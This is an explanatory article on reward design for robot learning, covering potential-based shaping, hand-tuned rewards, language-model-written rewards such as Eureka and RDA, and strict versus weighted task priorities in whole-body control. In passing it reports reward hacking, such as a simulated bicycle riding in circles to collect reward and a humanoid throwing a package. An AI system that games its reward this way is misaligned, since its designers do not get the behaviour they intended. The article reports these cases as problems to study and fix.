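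### Shaping that leaves the ranking unchanged

Shaping terms can make a sparse reward dense, but they can also change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives every state a number. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, suggest minus the distance to the target for a robot arm. For each move from a state s to a state s′, the arm then receives an extra reward of

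γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, these extra rewards add the following amount to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same cancellation happens between each bracket and the next, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left.

If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the first part shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state. The shaped return is then the original return minus Φ(s₀). No policy can influence its starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, and the ranking of all policies, good and bad, stays the same.

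For example, suppose the arm is 2 cm from the target and γ = 0.99. Moving 1 cm closer earns 0.99 × (−1) + 2 = 1.01. Moving back earns 0.99 × (−2) + 1 = −0.98, which is worth −0.97 after one step of discounting. The round trip is therefore worth 0.04, the same as standing still for two steps, so the arm gains nothing by going back and forth.

The proof requires Φ to be zero when a run ends. If a simulator cuts a run off after 100 steps and the designer doesn't set Φ to zero there, 37% of the last state's potential remains in the return, and policies that happen to stop close to the target get a bonus. Φ must also be zero when a collision ends the run, even if the arm is still far from the target.

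Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward except rescaling can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer who makes such a change therefore needs to know something more about the environment to be safe.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) gives an example of shaping without a potential. A simulated bicycle had to stay upright and reach a goal. It received a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on the half of each lap that approached the goal. This was an early case of reward hacking. With a potential, the penalty for driving away would have cancelled the reward for approaching, apart from discounting.

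The theorem does not guarantee faster learning, and a poor potential can slow it down. The ideal potential is the highest expected return available from each state, which a designer would know only after solving the task. With this potential, the best action earns 0 on average and every worse action earns less, so the robot only has to look one step ahead.

The penalties in the walking reward do not have this form. A torque penalty depends on how the robot moves, and no later reward cancels it, so it changes which policy is best. Designers often intend this change because they want the robot to wear out its motors less. But the shaping theorem does not cover these penalties, so a wrong weight can make an unwanted policy the best one.

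### Tuning by trial and error

In practice, engineers train a policy, look at what it does, change the reward and train again. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A reward tuned this way can *overfit*, which means it works well with the learning algorithm used during tuning but badly with others.

They tested this in their grid world of hunger and thirst. They chose each of a reward's four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, then dropped the rewards that obviously encode the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196. They trained Q-learning, a basic algorithm, with each reward under several settings and counted the steps without hunger over all of training.

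How well a reward worked depended heavily on the settings. One reward gave the agent 0.1 when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 repetitions, it led to about 94,000 steps without hunger when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 13,000 when it was 0.99. Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards under each setting and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's success under one setting was almost no help in predicting its success under another.

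Rankings of 107 rewards across four learning algorithms, three of them based on neural networks, agreed little better, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.25. The most extreme reward averaged 232,055 steps with one algorithm and 107 with another. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. That gap is still large, but the change suggests that chance had exaggerated the first one. Because each ranking used averages of only ten runs, noise also lowers the correlations. The experiments show that overfitting happens, but they probably understate how much the rankings agree.

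In a study by Booth and colleagues, 30 people had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried 4.1 rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% of participants added shaping. Rewards from 83% of participants worked when food and water lay in adjacent corners, so many of the faulty rewards failed only in the harder layouts.

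Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did far better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, one participant's discarded reward led to 138,092 steps without hunger, compared with 1,031 for the submitted reward. Such a choice may have been reasonable for someone competing for a bonus with their own algorithm. It causes problems when others adopt the reward or use it to compare algorithms, because the comparison favours whichever algorithm the reward was tuned for.

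Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. One specifies the task and stays fixed. The designer can freely tune the other to help a particular algorithm learn.

### Checks on published driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks for flaws in a reward function and apply them to 19 papers on training simulated cars. Four checks find outright errors: unsafe shaping, ranking two runs in the wrong order, too much tolerance for risk, and loopholes that trained policies exploit. The other four are warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the problem.

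Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, for instance by rewarding a car for staying in the middle of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. That penalty also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian who behaves unpredictably. Knox and colleagues examined ten papers closely and found that eight used shaping. None of the eight separated it from the true reward or discussed whether it changed the best policy.

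The preference check compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail to calculate the return for both cars. In seven of those nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

The risk check is a calculation of how often a car can crash before parking becomes a better choice than driving. Muslimani and colleagues' rewards for a car are 10 for a safe drive and −50 for a crash, which puts the break-even point at one crash in six trips. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that is one crash every 55 km. A break-even point of one crash every 500,000 km would require a penalty of about 500,000.

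Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often a drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would have been acceptable. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply, but they do apply to the other eight.

One reason to keep the collision penalty low during training is that an untrained car crashes often, and a severe penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small weight on collisions and raise it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward reflects the real tolerance for risk. But this takes planning, and trial and error was the norm here too. Researchers described how they had designed the rewards in eight papers, and in all eight cases they had tuned the reward by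 hand until the car drove satisfactorily.

Some of the same checks raise questions about the walking reward above. Its penalties on joint speed, joint acceleration and changes of command overlap, so a designer who wants smoother motion can adjust several weights but has little way of telling which one produced the result. The gait terms also break a rule that Knox and colleagues take from the standard textbooks, that a reward should measure outcomes and not how the robot achieves them. Breaking this rule is easier to justify for walking robots than for cars, since a simulator can't directly measure whether a gait will work on hardware.

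### Shorter lists and recorded motion

Writing rewards may be getting easier. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) note that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20 terms, but they use fewer than ten. Their robots are rewarded for following the commanded speed and turning rate, for lifting their feet to the right height and for every time step without a fall. They are penalized for leaning, for straying far from a default posture, for crossing or twisting their feet and for changing their actions abruptly. There is no separate penalty on torque or joint acceleration.

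With this reward, simulated models of two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, learned to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes using a single graphics card, and the trained policies also ran on the real robots. Nearly the same terms worked for both robots and three learning algorithms, which is some evidence against overfitting, although the oldest algorithm, PPO, learned more slowly and struggled when strong pushes came every few seconds. The experiments show that a short list of terms can be enough, but they don't show that the extra terms were useless, because they vary the algorithm and its settings without comparing the short list with a long one.

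Much of the design work moves from the reward terms to the rest of the training setup. Seo and colleagues start with small penalties and increase them as the robot stays up longer, much as Knox and colleagues suggested for collisions. They end a run when anything but a foot touches the ground, and they use mirrored data to encourage a symmetrical walk. They push the robot and randomly vary friction, mass, motor response and delays, within ranges that someone has to choose. They command the robot to stand still 20% of the time so that it doesn't learn to march on the spot. Designers can also replace some penalties with constraints, which need less retuning from robot to robot, according to research that Park and colleagues cite.

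Recorded human motion can replace more of the handwritten description. The robot earns a reward for staying close to the recording at each moment, so engineers don't have to define a good step in formulas. Seo and colleagues used the reward from an earlier project, BeyondMimic, to train the G1 to dance for more than two minutes, lift a box and push an object, and then ran the policies on the real robot. *FastDSAC* (2026) also reuses an established set-up, changing only a few settings such as the discount factor, to make a real G1 squat, carry, walk and squat again. Other teams can evidently adopt a working tracking reward with little new design.

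Tracking a recording still involves weights. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) scores each kind of error e by w × exp(−‖e‖/σ), where the weight w is the term's maximum reward and the scale σ sets how quickly the reward drops as the error grows. For its four-legged robot, an error of 0.01 in the measured direction of gravity lowers that term's reward by 63%, because σ is 0.01. The same numerical error in foot position lowers its term's reward by only 0.5%, because σ is 2. The designer has to choose w and σ for each of the six tracking terms.

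This reward keeps many of the old penalties, including those for torque, joint acceleration, changes of action and unwanted contacts. It subtracts 1,000 if a run ends early, as much as 87 steps of perfect tracking can add. For the two humanoids, it also includes penalties for sliding feet, tilted soles and too wide a stance, with separate weights for each robot.

The recording becomes part of the specification. Engineers have to choose it and adapt it to a robot whose limbs and joints differ from a person's. The recording shows only how one person moved on one occasion. If the robot has to lift a heavier box than the person did, it may need to lean back further, but a reward for staying close to the recording would penalize that.

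## Rewards written and revised by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used large language models to do much of this trial and error. A model writes the reward as a short program, a policy is trained with it in simulation, and the model revises the program based on the result. An engineer still describes the task and, in most methods, provides a way to score the trained policy.

### One round of the loop

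*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing methods in which language models write and revise rewards. It traces one round of one such method, Eureka, on a task from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In this task, the arm has to press a button.

1. The language model receives the task description and information about the simulator, often its source code, but not the reward that came with the task. It writes eight candidate rewards.
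2. The software checks that each program runs and returns valid numbers. All eight pass.
3. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, trains one policy with each candidate for a million simulator steps.
4. The benchmark measures how often each policy presses the button. The best policy succeeds in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.
5. Eureka keeps the best candidate and drops the other seven. The model then sees how each term of the winning reward, such as those for reaching and pressing, changed during training, and it writes a revised version.

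*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives the language model a record of each reward term's value during training, called "reward reflection", because a success rate alone doesn't show what to revise. For example, if the reaching term climbs to its maximum while the pressing term stays near zero, the arm gets to the button without pushing it, so the reward for pushing may be too small or come too late. Without this record, the average score on nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

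The original Eureka used GPT-4 and ran five rounds of 16 candidate rewards. Ma and colleagues tested it on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and claimed that it outperformed rewards written by human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it corresponds to 24 tasks, and in their detailed results they describe Eureka as better than or on a par with the human reward on that many. The comparison was also slightly uneven in other ways. Researchers had tuned the training settings for the human rewards, but Eureka could search for rewards that did well on the same task metric later used to evaluate it.

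Eureka also helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations, then trained further on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. A policy trained on the full sequence from the start could not complete one cycle.

### Judging policies from video

Eureka needs a numerical score for the task, and many tasks don't have one. Some methods instead use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to evaluate recordings of the robot. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, RDA.

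RDA first splits the written instruction into subtasks, about five for a simple task and ten for a long one. The model then writes a reward with terms for the subtasks, each scaled between 0 and 1. After training, it scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and explains each score, using 20 images from each of three runs per policy and the values of the reward terms. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score. Before the next round, the model may reword one subtask, and it revises the reward to match.

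In one example, a humanoid had to push a package to a target with its hands, but it leaned its torso against the package instead. The language model detected the weak hand contact and reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. In the revised program, it multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. With scores of 0.8 and 0.1, the humanoid would receive only a tenth of the reward for movement.

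Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' hand-written rewards on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. GPT-5 wrote the rewards for both RDA and Eureka. "Alignment" in the table is GPT-4.1's rating of how well videos of the policy match the instruction.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
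|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Hand-written | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

RDA's main gain is in alignment on the humanoid tasks, where Eureka's policy threw the package to the target. But no people rated these videos. RDA searches for rewards that lead to high scores from one vision-language model, then another grades the result, and the two may make the same mistakes. The scale is also unclear, because Lee and colleagues describe dividing grades from 1 to 5 by five, which makes 0.2 the lowest possible score, yet they report 0.08 for the hand-written reward on the package task.

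RDA's parts were added to Eureka one at a time on the package task and a charger-plugging task. Starting each round from the best earlier policy raised success from 0.50 to 0.55 and alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the video analysis raised success to 0.83 and alignment to 0.82, and adding the subtasks raised them to 1.0 and 0.84. Most of the gain came from the video analysis. The contribution of the subtasks is uncertain because the test covered only two tasks, with three repetitions.

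RDA organises the reward and the feedback by subtask, but the policy still maximises a single total reward. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball repeatedly discouraged the humanoid from exploring throws. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input.

A vision-language model also judges some policies more accurately than others. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares human and model ratings of task completion with benchmark scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Human ratings differed from the scores by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was good or bad. The model matched people on poor policies, but on the best ones its average difference was about 0.42. Part of the gap may come from flaws in the benchmark scores. If the model's ratings are wrong, a search that relies on them will have trouble distinguishing a good policy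 from a very good one.

### Six methods on the same budget

Papers on automated reward design use different language models, tasks and amounts of training, so their results are hard to compare. BIRD runs six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, on 21 simulated tasks from four collections. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and each search trained 40 policies, or four with the CARD method.

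REvolve came first on three of the four collections and second to RDA on HumanoidBench. It keeps several small populations of rewards and creates new rewards by altering or combining their members, whereas Eureka revises only the best reward. No other method consistently beat the rest. RDA's results were uneven on HumanoidBench and on a set of care tasks such as feeding and scratching an itch, where success can depend on contact forces that a camera doesn't show.

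Because of the equal budget, Eureka and REvolve generated half as many candidates per round as in their original papers, and REvolve had three populations instead of thirteen. The ranking might differ at full size. CARD saves training by first checking whether a new reward ranks stored successful runs above failed ones. It used about a tenth of the simulator steps and did worse, but by less than one would expect from such a cut, which suggests that much of the training is wasted.

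These savings matter because searches are expensive. Lee and colleagues needed 240 to 360 GPU hours for one humanoid task.

The BIRD experiments also switched 30 design choices on and off in Eureka, RDA and CARD, using nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- evaluating the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, not the last version
- summarising the feedback for the language model
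- ranking candidates by task success
- including the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

Most of the other choices, such as adding advice on reward engineering to the prompt or keeping a population of 16 rewards, had small or inconclusive effects. Among 30 choices tested with 95% confidence intervals, about one is likely to look helpful by chance, so one of the four may be a fluke.

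Another experiment gave Eureka 16 candidate rewards and varied the number of rounds. On seven of ten Meta-World tasks, writing all 16 at once worked about as well as revising one reward 16 times. On the other three (opening a drawer, inserting a peg and moving an object), a single round did worst. Feedback therefore seems to help when the first drafts don't already solve the task.

The benchmark's designers then looked for a better method by changing RDA step by step. After 24 attempts on four Meta-World tasks, they had a recipe called ERA-U, which led RDA by 0.21 in success rate on those tasks. It makes five additions to RDA:

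- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- The search evaluates the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward.
- The judge gives a continuous score, twice.
- The judge also sees the simulator's state.
- A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

A variant, ERA-S, ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward or success signal instead of the video score. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and excluding the seven tasks used in development did not change that order. ERA-U's lead over REvolve may be within the margin of error, since the paper also ranks ERA-U above every method with access to the benchmark's signal "except REvolve". The same team built the benchmark, ERA-S and ERA-U, and tried only one model for writing rewards, so an independent test with other models would be useful.

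### Why later rounds mostly change weights

Extra rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains in the BIRD experiments. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, this is probably because most of the reward programs are weighted sums and later rounds mainly adjust their coefficients.

The prompts encourage this. Lee and colleagues instruct the model, for both RDA and their version of Eureka, to multiply each term by a weight and add the results. In later rounds they ask for one modification that addresses the main failures, and a new weight is the smallest change that meets the request. The model can also make larger changes. In the package reward, it made the reward for movement depend on hand contact after receiving feedback that described what the humanoid was doing wrong.

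BIRD also uses a measure called EPIC to find how far each round's best reward is from the benchmark's hand-written one. EPIC ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping, and is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies. On Meta-World, three of the four methods tested had distances of about 0.2, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and it rose in ten. A smaller distance didn't predict a higher score.

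This is consistent with later rounds retuning weights but doesn't prove it, because a reward can change a lot and remain equally far from the reference. It does show that the search improves policies without rediscovering the human reward. In 2023, Ma and colleagues similarly found that Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with human ones and often worked better.

### Reward models trained on robot video

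A reward program needs variables such as the distance between a charger and a socket. A simulator provides them, but a real robot may have only camera images. Researchers therefore also train models to estimate from video how much of the task the robot has completed. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work.

The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time, so frame 50 of a successful 200-frame run gets a label of 25%. These labels can misstate progress, because a robot may spend half its time aligning a peg without visible progress, or drop the peg and have to start again. Successful demonstrations also contain few examples of failure. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes some remedies, such as ReWiND's method of playing runs backwards to imitate failures. *Robometer* (2026) presents a model that estimates progress and success for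 every frame and also learns from comparisons between whole runs.

A common test checks whether later frames of a successful run get higher scores. A model that only measured elapsed time would pass it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for tests on runs with failures, pauses and recoveries, and *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) provides such a benchmark. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a better trained policy does not prove the progress estimates are accurate, since exploration and the choice of learning algorithm also affect the policy.

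Other errors come from the models' limited memory and resolution. If a robot has to move several identical cups, picking up the first looks almost the same as picking up the second, so a model given only a few recent frames can't determine how many cups the robot has already moved. Models that sample few frames can miss a slipping grip. Large models are also slow, which makes it hard to compute a reward at every control step.

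How much an error matters depends on how the engineer uses the estimate. If the robot receives a true success reward plus the change in estimated progress, in the potential-based form described earlier, a wrong estimate can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best. If the reward at every step is the estimate itself, the robot can collect more reward by staying where the estimate is high.

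Mistakes about success are more serious, because they change what the robot learns to do. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) gives a reward when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85, and treats that moment as the end of the run. The paper checks its reward models on about 10,000 runs from each of four sets of tasks, and stresses *precision*, the share of runs judged successful that actually succeeded.

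Precision can be low even when a model seems accurate. Suppose a robot early in training succeeds in 5% of its runs, and the model rewards 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. In 1,000 runs, it rewards 45 successes and 95 failures, so its precision, the share of rewarded runs that were successes, is 32%.

### Finding weights and saying what is wanted

Ma and colleagues also started Eureka from human-written rewards. On every task they tried this way, the resulting reward outperformed both the human one and the one Eureka wrote from scratch, even when the human reward was poor. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them. If this is right, Eureka helps by automating how those quantities are combined.

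The search still depends on how success is measured. Ma and colleagues showed 20 people two videos of a running humanoid. One showed a policy trained with the Eureka reward that did best on the task metric, and the other showed a policy trained with a reward revised using a person's written comments. A large majority preferred the second policy, which ran a bit slower but had a safer and more stable gait. Some high-scoring policies in BIRD also moved in ways that people found unnatural.

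A written instruction can express more of the intention, but someone has to write it. HumanoidBench provides no task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. Their description of the package task requires the humanoid to stand behind the package and "maintain contact", so throwing it counts as a failure. If they had only asked for the package to reach the target, throwing it would have been a correct solution.

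Even a careful instruction rarely specifies the trade-offs. GPT-5's first reward for plugging in a charger had weights of 1.5 for holding it, 2 for bringing it close to the socket and 8 for success, though the instruction gave no such numbers. All the terms except success add up to at most 6.8 per step. If a run continues after the charger is in, staying plugged in earns the most reward. But if success ended the run, then with the discount factor of 0.95 that Lee and colleagues used, the arm could earn up to about 130 by hovering just short of the socket and less than 15 by plugging the charger in at once. People in the grid-world study made the same mistake.

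Training would probably expose that mistake, because the arm would never plug the charger in. A bad trade-off that leaves the success rate high is harder to catch. Suppose a search for the arm's reward ranks candidates by how often the hand reaches its target within five seconds, whether or not it touches the cube. A reward with a low collision penalty may well rank first, because pushing past the cube is quick. Its penalty then reflects what helped the arm arrive on time, which may be far from how bad the designer considers a collision.

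## Strict priorities in robot control

Engineers who have a model of a robot's joints can give avoiding the cube strict priority over reaching the target, without choosing a collision penalty. Their controllers calculate new joint speeds or torques hundreds of times a second, and a less important task can affect them only in ways that don't interfere with more important tasks.

Robots often have more joints than a task needs, which makes them *redundant* for that task. For example, the position and orientation of a hand can be described with six numbers, but the Panda arm has seven joints, not counting its gripper. It can therefore swing its elbow while its hand stays still.

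### Using only the leftover freedom

The *Jacobian* J of a task is a matrix that converts the joint speeds q̇ into the speed v of whatever the task controls, such as the hand:

v = Jq̇.

The entries of J depend on the robot's posture, so the controller recalculates them as the robot moves. The *null space* of J contains all the joint speeds that J converts to zero, such as those that swing the Panda's elbow without moving its hand.

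To produce a desired speed v, the controller can set the joint speeds to J⁺v, where J⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse* of J. These are the smallest joint speeds that produce a speed as close to v as possible. Multiplying any joint speeds by the matrix N = I − J⁺J, where I is the identity matrix, removes the part that would affect the task. *ToMPC* (2026), a paper on safe manipulation, still describes task priority in these terms.

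*Task-Priority Based Redundancy Control of Robot Manipulators* (Nakamura, Hanafusa and Yoshikawa, 1987) divides a robot's task into ranked subtasks and combines them using pseudo-inverses. With two subtasks, the first has Jacobian J₁ and desired velocity v₁, and the second has J₂ and v₂.

1. The best solutions for task 1 are q̇ = J₁⁺v₁ + N₁z, where z can be any joint speeds.
2. Inserting this into task 2's equation, J₂q̇ = v₂, gives J₂N₁z = v₂ − J₂J₁⁺v₁. The right-hand side is the speed that task 2 still lacks after task 1.
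3. The pseudo-inverse of J₂N₁ gives the best z.

The result, which *Improving Redundancy Availability* (2020) writes in the same form, is

q̇ = J₁⁺v₁ + N₁(J₂N₁)⁺(v₂ − J₂J₁⁺v₁).

The second part cannot disturb task 1, because J₁N₁ = 0. In 1991, Bruno Siciliano and Jean-Jacques Slotine extended the method to any number of tasks by repeating these steps in whatever freedom remains.

For example, suppose a robot has two joint speeds, x and y. Task 1 requires x + y = 1, task 2 requires x = 2 and task 3 requires y = 1. The robot can meet any two of these requirements but not all three.

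For task 1, the pseudo-inverse divides the speed equally, so x and y are both 0.5. The null space consists of equal and opposite speeds, since these add up to zero. Task 2 requires x to be 1.5 higher, so the controller adds 1.5 to x and subtracts 1.5 from y. This gives (2, −1), which meets tasks 1 and 2 exactly. No freedom is left for task 3, so the controller drops it, and y is −1 instead of 1.

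*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes a simpler scheme that calculates each task's command as if it were the only task, then filters that command. In the example, task 2 alone would give (2, 0), which the filter turns into (1, −1). Adding task 1's command gives (1.5, −0.5), which still meets task 1 but misses task 2 by 0.5, even though the robot could have met both.

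The alternative is to minimise a weighted sum of the squared misses:

w₁(x + y − 1)² + w₂(x − 2)² + w₃(y − 1)².

| Method | x | y | Miss on task 1 | Miss on task 2 | Miss on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weights 1, 1, 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Weights 100, 1, 1 | 1.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Weights 10,000, 100, 1 | 1.98 | −0.98 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 1.98 |

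If task 1 has weight w and the others have weight 1, the miss on task 1 is e = 2/(1 + 2w). Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives we + x − 2 = 0 and we + y − 1 = 0. Adding these and replacing x + y with 1 + e gives (1 + 2w)e = 2. The miss shrinks as w grows but never reaches zero, because a very small miss, once squared, adds almost nothing to the total being minimized.

Raising only the first weight also leads to the wrong solution. The speeds approach (1, 0), where tasks 2 and 3 share the loss equally. To get close to the strict solution, the designer has to spread out all the weights, as in the last row.

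### Adding limits

Many requirements are limits rather than exact targets. For example, a joint must not turn past its stop, and the hand must stay at least a certain distance from the cube. Engineers have often replaced such a limit with a push away from the obstacle. Escande, Mansard and Wieber (2014), in *Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, point out that this push is unsuitable as a top priority because it acts even when the obstacle is far away.

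Their method handles limits directly through quadratic programming, which minimises a quadratic quantity, here a sum of squares, subject to linear conditions. At each priority level k, the conditions are A_k q̇ ≤ b_k + w_k, where w_k measures how far the robot violates the limit A_k q̇ ≤ b_k. The solver minimises violations in order of priority. It finds the smallest possible violation at level 1, then the smallest at level 2 that does not increase the level 1 violation, and so on.

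If a limit of y ≥ −0.2 ranks above all three tasks, the two-joint robot's solution changes from (2, −1) to (1.2, −0.2). The robot then meets task 1 but misses task 2 by 0.8.

Solving the levels one after another is slow because each new level can change which limits matter. For example, when a humanoid reaches forward with one hand, its balance limits how far it can lean forward. If a lower-priority task then makes it reach far back with the other hand, the backward limit matters instead. Escande and colleagues solve all levels together and start from the limits that mattered in the previous control cycle. In tests with HRP-2, a humanoid with 36 degrees of freedom, this reduced the average calculation time from 2.61 to 0.59 milliseconds.

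In one simulation, the robot HRP-2 had six tasks, from most to least important: respect its joint limits, keep its feet in position, keep its balance, grasp a ball, keep the ball in view, and stand in a comfortable, well-centred posture. Its compromises followed from this order and were not programmed separately. When the ball was far to the left, the robot gave up the comfortable posture and reached it. When the ball was too far to the right to reach, the robot also lost sight of it and stopped as close to it as balance allowed.

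### The costs of strictness

Strict priorities can produce extreme speeds when two tasks almost contradict each other. Suppose task 2 in the example becomes x + 1.01y = 2. The only way to meet tasks 1 and 2 is now x = −99 and y = 100. If the coefficient 1.01 then falls to 1, the two tasks contradict each other. The controller drops task 2 and uses the remaining freedom for task 3, so the speeds jump to (0, 1).

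Something similar happens in *singular* configurations, where a robot cannot move in some direction, such as when its arm is fully stretched. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) warns of large, unstable movements near these configurations. Escande and colleagues note that controllers without priorities have singularities too. They suggest damping the motion, limiting speed or acceleration, or removing the affected task.

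Changing the order of tasks can also make the solution jump. If tasks 2 and 3 swap places, it changes from (2, −1) to (0, 1) within one control cycle, which no real motor can follow. Escande and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee smooth motion when a task is added or removed. *Recursive Hierarchical Projection for Whole-Body Control with Task Priority Transition* (2021) addresses such changes, with tests in a simulation of the upper body of Walker X, another humanoid.

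Lower-priority tasks may also get no degrees of freedom. If a robot has n degrees of freedom and its first two compatible tasks use m₁ and m₂ of them, n − m₁ − m₂ are left. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* notes that once none are left, adding further tasks is useless. A Panda arm that holds its hand in a fixed position and orientation can still control the height of its elbow, but then it has no freedom for a third task, and a strict controller won't move the hand even slightly to allow one.

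### The case for soft weights

Weighted controllers avoid some of these problems. With equal weights, the two nearly contradictory tasks above lead to speeds of about 0.5 and 1 instead of −99 and 100, and the robot misses each target by about 0.5. *Predictive Whole-Body Control of Humanoid Robot Locomotion* (2020) explains that every task in a weighted sum discourages solutions that suit one task but are inefficient for the rest. However, less important tasks then affect even the most important one.

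According to the 2025 survey, weighted controllers are common because they are easy to set up and quick to compute. Speed is now a weaker reason to choose them. In *Whole-Body Control Framework for Humanoid Robots with Heavy Limbs* (2025), a hierarchical optimisation averaged 0.53 milliseconds per cycle on a real humanoid, fast enough for 1,000 updates a second.

Weighted controllers can also be hard to set up. In *Automatic Tuning and Selection of Whole-Body Controllers*, D'Elia, Mouret and colleagues say that tuning by hand is time-consuming and produces a controller that doesn't generalise well to varied tasks. They instead search automatically for good combinations of weights and gains, where the gains set how strongly the controller corrects errors. The best combinations also worked on TALOS, a commercial humanoid.

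*Compliant Hierarchical Control for Arbitrary Equality and Inequality Tasks* (2024) combines both approaches by keeping a strict order between levels and allowing weights within each level. A designer could put joint limits and balance on strict levels, then use weights to divide the remaining freedom of motion between the two hands.

*Benchmarking Whole‐Body Controllers on the TALOS Humanoid Robot* (Ramuzat, Stasse and Boria, 2022) compares strict and weighted controllers in simulation. The strict controller ranked the feet first, then the height of the centre of mass, its horizontal position, the orientation of the waist and the overall posture. The weighted controller also treated the feet as strict constraints, but gave the centre of mass a weight of 1,000, the waist 1 and the posture 0.1. The researchers found these weights by trial and error, guided by a rule of thumb.

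When both controllers sent position commands to the joints, the robot walked about equally well with either one on flat ground. The weighted controller used less energy. On tilted platforms and stairs, the robot swayed more with the strict controller, and after climbing the stairs it ended up too far to the right because its feet had slipped. But the strict controller needed the least computing time, contrary to the usual view that weighted controllers are faster.

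This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of strict priorities, because the controllers also differed in other ways. The strict controller calculated speeds, whereas the weighted one calculated accelerations and had an extra task that kept the body's rotation small. That task can matter a lot. Without it, a third controller, which was also weighted but commanded torques, could not complete a walk with 60 cm steps. A fair test would give both controllers the same tasks and the same type of command, and change only whether the priorities are strict or weighted.

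### Brooks's layers

In the methods above, several tasks share the joints at once. A robot can also let one behaviour override another. Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, built a wheeled robot this way. Its lowest layer avoided contact with objects, the next made it wander, and the third made it explore.

Each layer consisted of modules, small programs that sent one another messages. In the lowest layer, a module called Feelforce treated every object the sonar detected as a repelling force and added these forces up. A second module, Runaway, steered the robot away when the total force was large. In the second layer, Wander chose a new direction about every ten seconds, and Avoid adjusted that direction to go around obstacles. A command from Avoid replaced Runaway's for a set time. If the upper layer sent nothing, the lower one continued as before.

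The override replaces the whole command, even where the two behaviours are compatible. If task 1 in the two-joint example overrode task 2, the robot would move at (0.5, 0.5) and miss task 2, although (2, −1) achieves both tasks.

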